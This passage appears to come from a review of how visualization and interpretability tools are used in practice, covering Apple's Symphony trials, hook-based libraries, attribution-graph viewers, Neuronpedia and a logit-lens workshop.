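Three Apple teams tried Symphony on datasets related to their work. One team used machine learning to make apps more accessible and had a large collection of icon screenshots. A team member expected duplicates because a program had collected the images, but thought the team's procedures prevented the same icon from appearing in both the training and test data. Symphony's duplicate search, split by dataset, showed many icons in both.

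Such overlap makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model classifies 80% of new icons correctly and every icon it saw in training. If a quarter of the test icons are duplicates from the training set, its score will be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80, or 85%. The team member selected the duplicates to remove them from the test set later. They also noticed a loose cluster on the map and found that it contained PNG files from the test set, while the training set had only JPEG files. The team could then test whether the model worked equally well on both formats.

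Another team, which assembled datasets, found labelling errors it had suspected but had been unable to confirm. One member didn't understand the map at first and said it needed an introduction.

Bäuerle and colleagues describe these as deployments, but they observed each team for only 60 minutes. They had also sent each team a notebook with the team's data already loaded and suitable displays in place. The sessions therefore show what people can find once Symphony is running, but not whether busy engineers would set it up themselves, and setup was the main obstacle in the interviews. Bäuerle and colleagues also don't report whether the teams kept using Symphony, or how the icon model scored after the duplicates were removed.

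### What interpretability researchers use

Both interview studies predate ChatGPT and current large language models. The best recent evidence about tools comes from people who study these models' internals, and much of their work starts in code.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of methods and tools, describes a library that lets researchers attach "hooks" to models such as GPT-2. A hook is a small function that runs at a chosen point while the model processes an input, and it can store, change or replace the activations at that point. For example, a hook could hold neuron B at zero in the toy question classifier. Researchers can repeat this for thousands of inputs without looking at a display.

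The review also recorded whether each method had an open-source implementation, which is evidence of availability, but it didn't count each tool's users. Similarly, users of the TransformerLens library can open their models in LIT, but this doesn't show that they do.

Changing architectures cause problems for code as well as for displays. In the widely used Hugging Face library, the list of layers is named "h" in GPT-2's code and "layers" in Llama's, so a script that reads layer 5 of one model fails on the other. Developers can rewrite every model in a common form, but they may introduce errors. *nnterp* (2025) presents a library that provides one set of names for many models while running the original Hugging Face code underneath. It also checks that the names refer to the right parts. The library is meant to reduce the work of switching models, much like the three function calls that connected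 a model to ActiVis.

Researchers use visual interfaces when they have to read many examples. At Anthropic, Ameisen and colleagues labelled and grouped features in their own interactive viewer, and Lindsey and colleagues relied on the resulting graphs throughout their study of Claude. Lindsey and colleagues could estimate how often a graph gave them satisfying insight, so they had clearly used the method many times in real work, but they belonged to the group that made the viewer. The open circuit-tracer library makes the same kind of interface available to others.

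Neuronpedia, the public website for browsing features, has at least one documented group of outside users, the visualization researchers who built ConceptViz and took its feature labels from the site. Visualization researchers had set out to supply tools to machine learning, but here they built on a tool from interpretability research.

This evidence does not show which tools the engineers who train commercial language models use day to day. Published papers on circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders describe the work of the specialists who wrote them. An interpretability team may study a model that another team trained, and that other team may never open the viewer.

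Easier access also doesn't guarantee that people can judge what they see. *PatchLens* (2026) describes a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens. A language model normally turns only its last layer's vector into predictions for the next word. The logit lens does this with the vectors from earlier layers too, so users can see the prediction develop. For the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the top prediction might be "Texas" at a middle layer and "Austin" at the last.

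The students worked in a prepared notebook, with the language model running on a remote service, so they avoided most of the setup that Apple's employees complained about. They made interesting observations but couldn't generalize them, and the usual logit lens displays didn't help them connect the results to the model. Several wouldn't give an opinion on interpretability techniques, or said that they trusted the logit lens because of the people running the workshop. A notebook can therefore save hours of installation without making users more certain about what a result means. The workshop is only weak evidence about engineers, who would start with more knowledge.

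### Borrowed ideas and similar ones

Visualization research could also influence model builders indirectly, through later tools that reuse its ideas. Some designers say where their ideas came from. Tenney and colleagues compare LIT's map of vectors to the Embedding Projector, and their example of a false phrase in a summary follows the steps of Seq2Seq-Vis. Wexler and colleagues say that one arrangement in the What-If Tool imitates a display from Manifold. Symphony includes a version of FairVis, a system for comparing a model's accuracy across groups such as older women and younger men. Ángel Alexander Cabrera led the work on FairVis before joining the Symphony project.

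Tool designers also borrowed from language-processing research. Strobelt and colleagues write that the controls for changing attention and the search in Seq2Seq-Vis follow a prototype that Jaesong Lee and colleagues presented at a language-processing conference in 2017.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's attribution graphs came from Summit's. Besides the name, both show internal features as nodes and influence as edges, and both let users look at examples that activate a node. These similarities could come from a shared source, since Hohman and colleagues name *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as an inspiration for Summit, and Chris Olah and Shan Carter worked on both that article and Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*. The methods behind the graphs are also different.

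Similar needs can also produce similar displays. LSTMVis lists passages that activate the same hidden states, and viewers for sparse autoencoders list texts that activate a feature. Users of both read the examples and try to work out what they have in common. Anyone who wants to know what an unlabelled number represents is likely to look at the inputs that make it large, whether or not they have seen LSTMVis.

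Martin Wattenberg, who helped design the What-If Tool, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It is plausible that he brought ideas from visualization to that group, but the author list doesn't show which ones, or which tools his co-authors use to study models.
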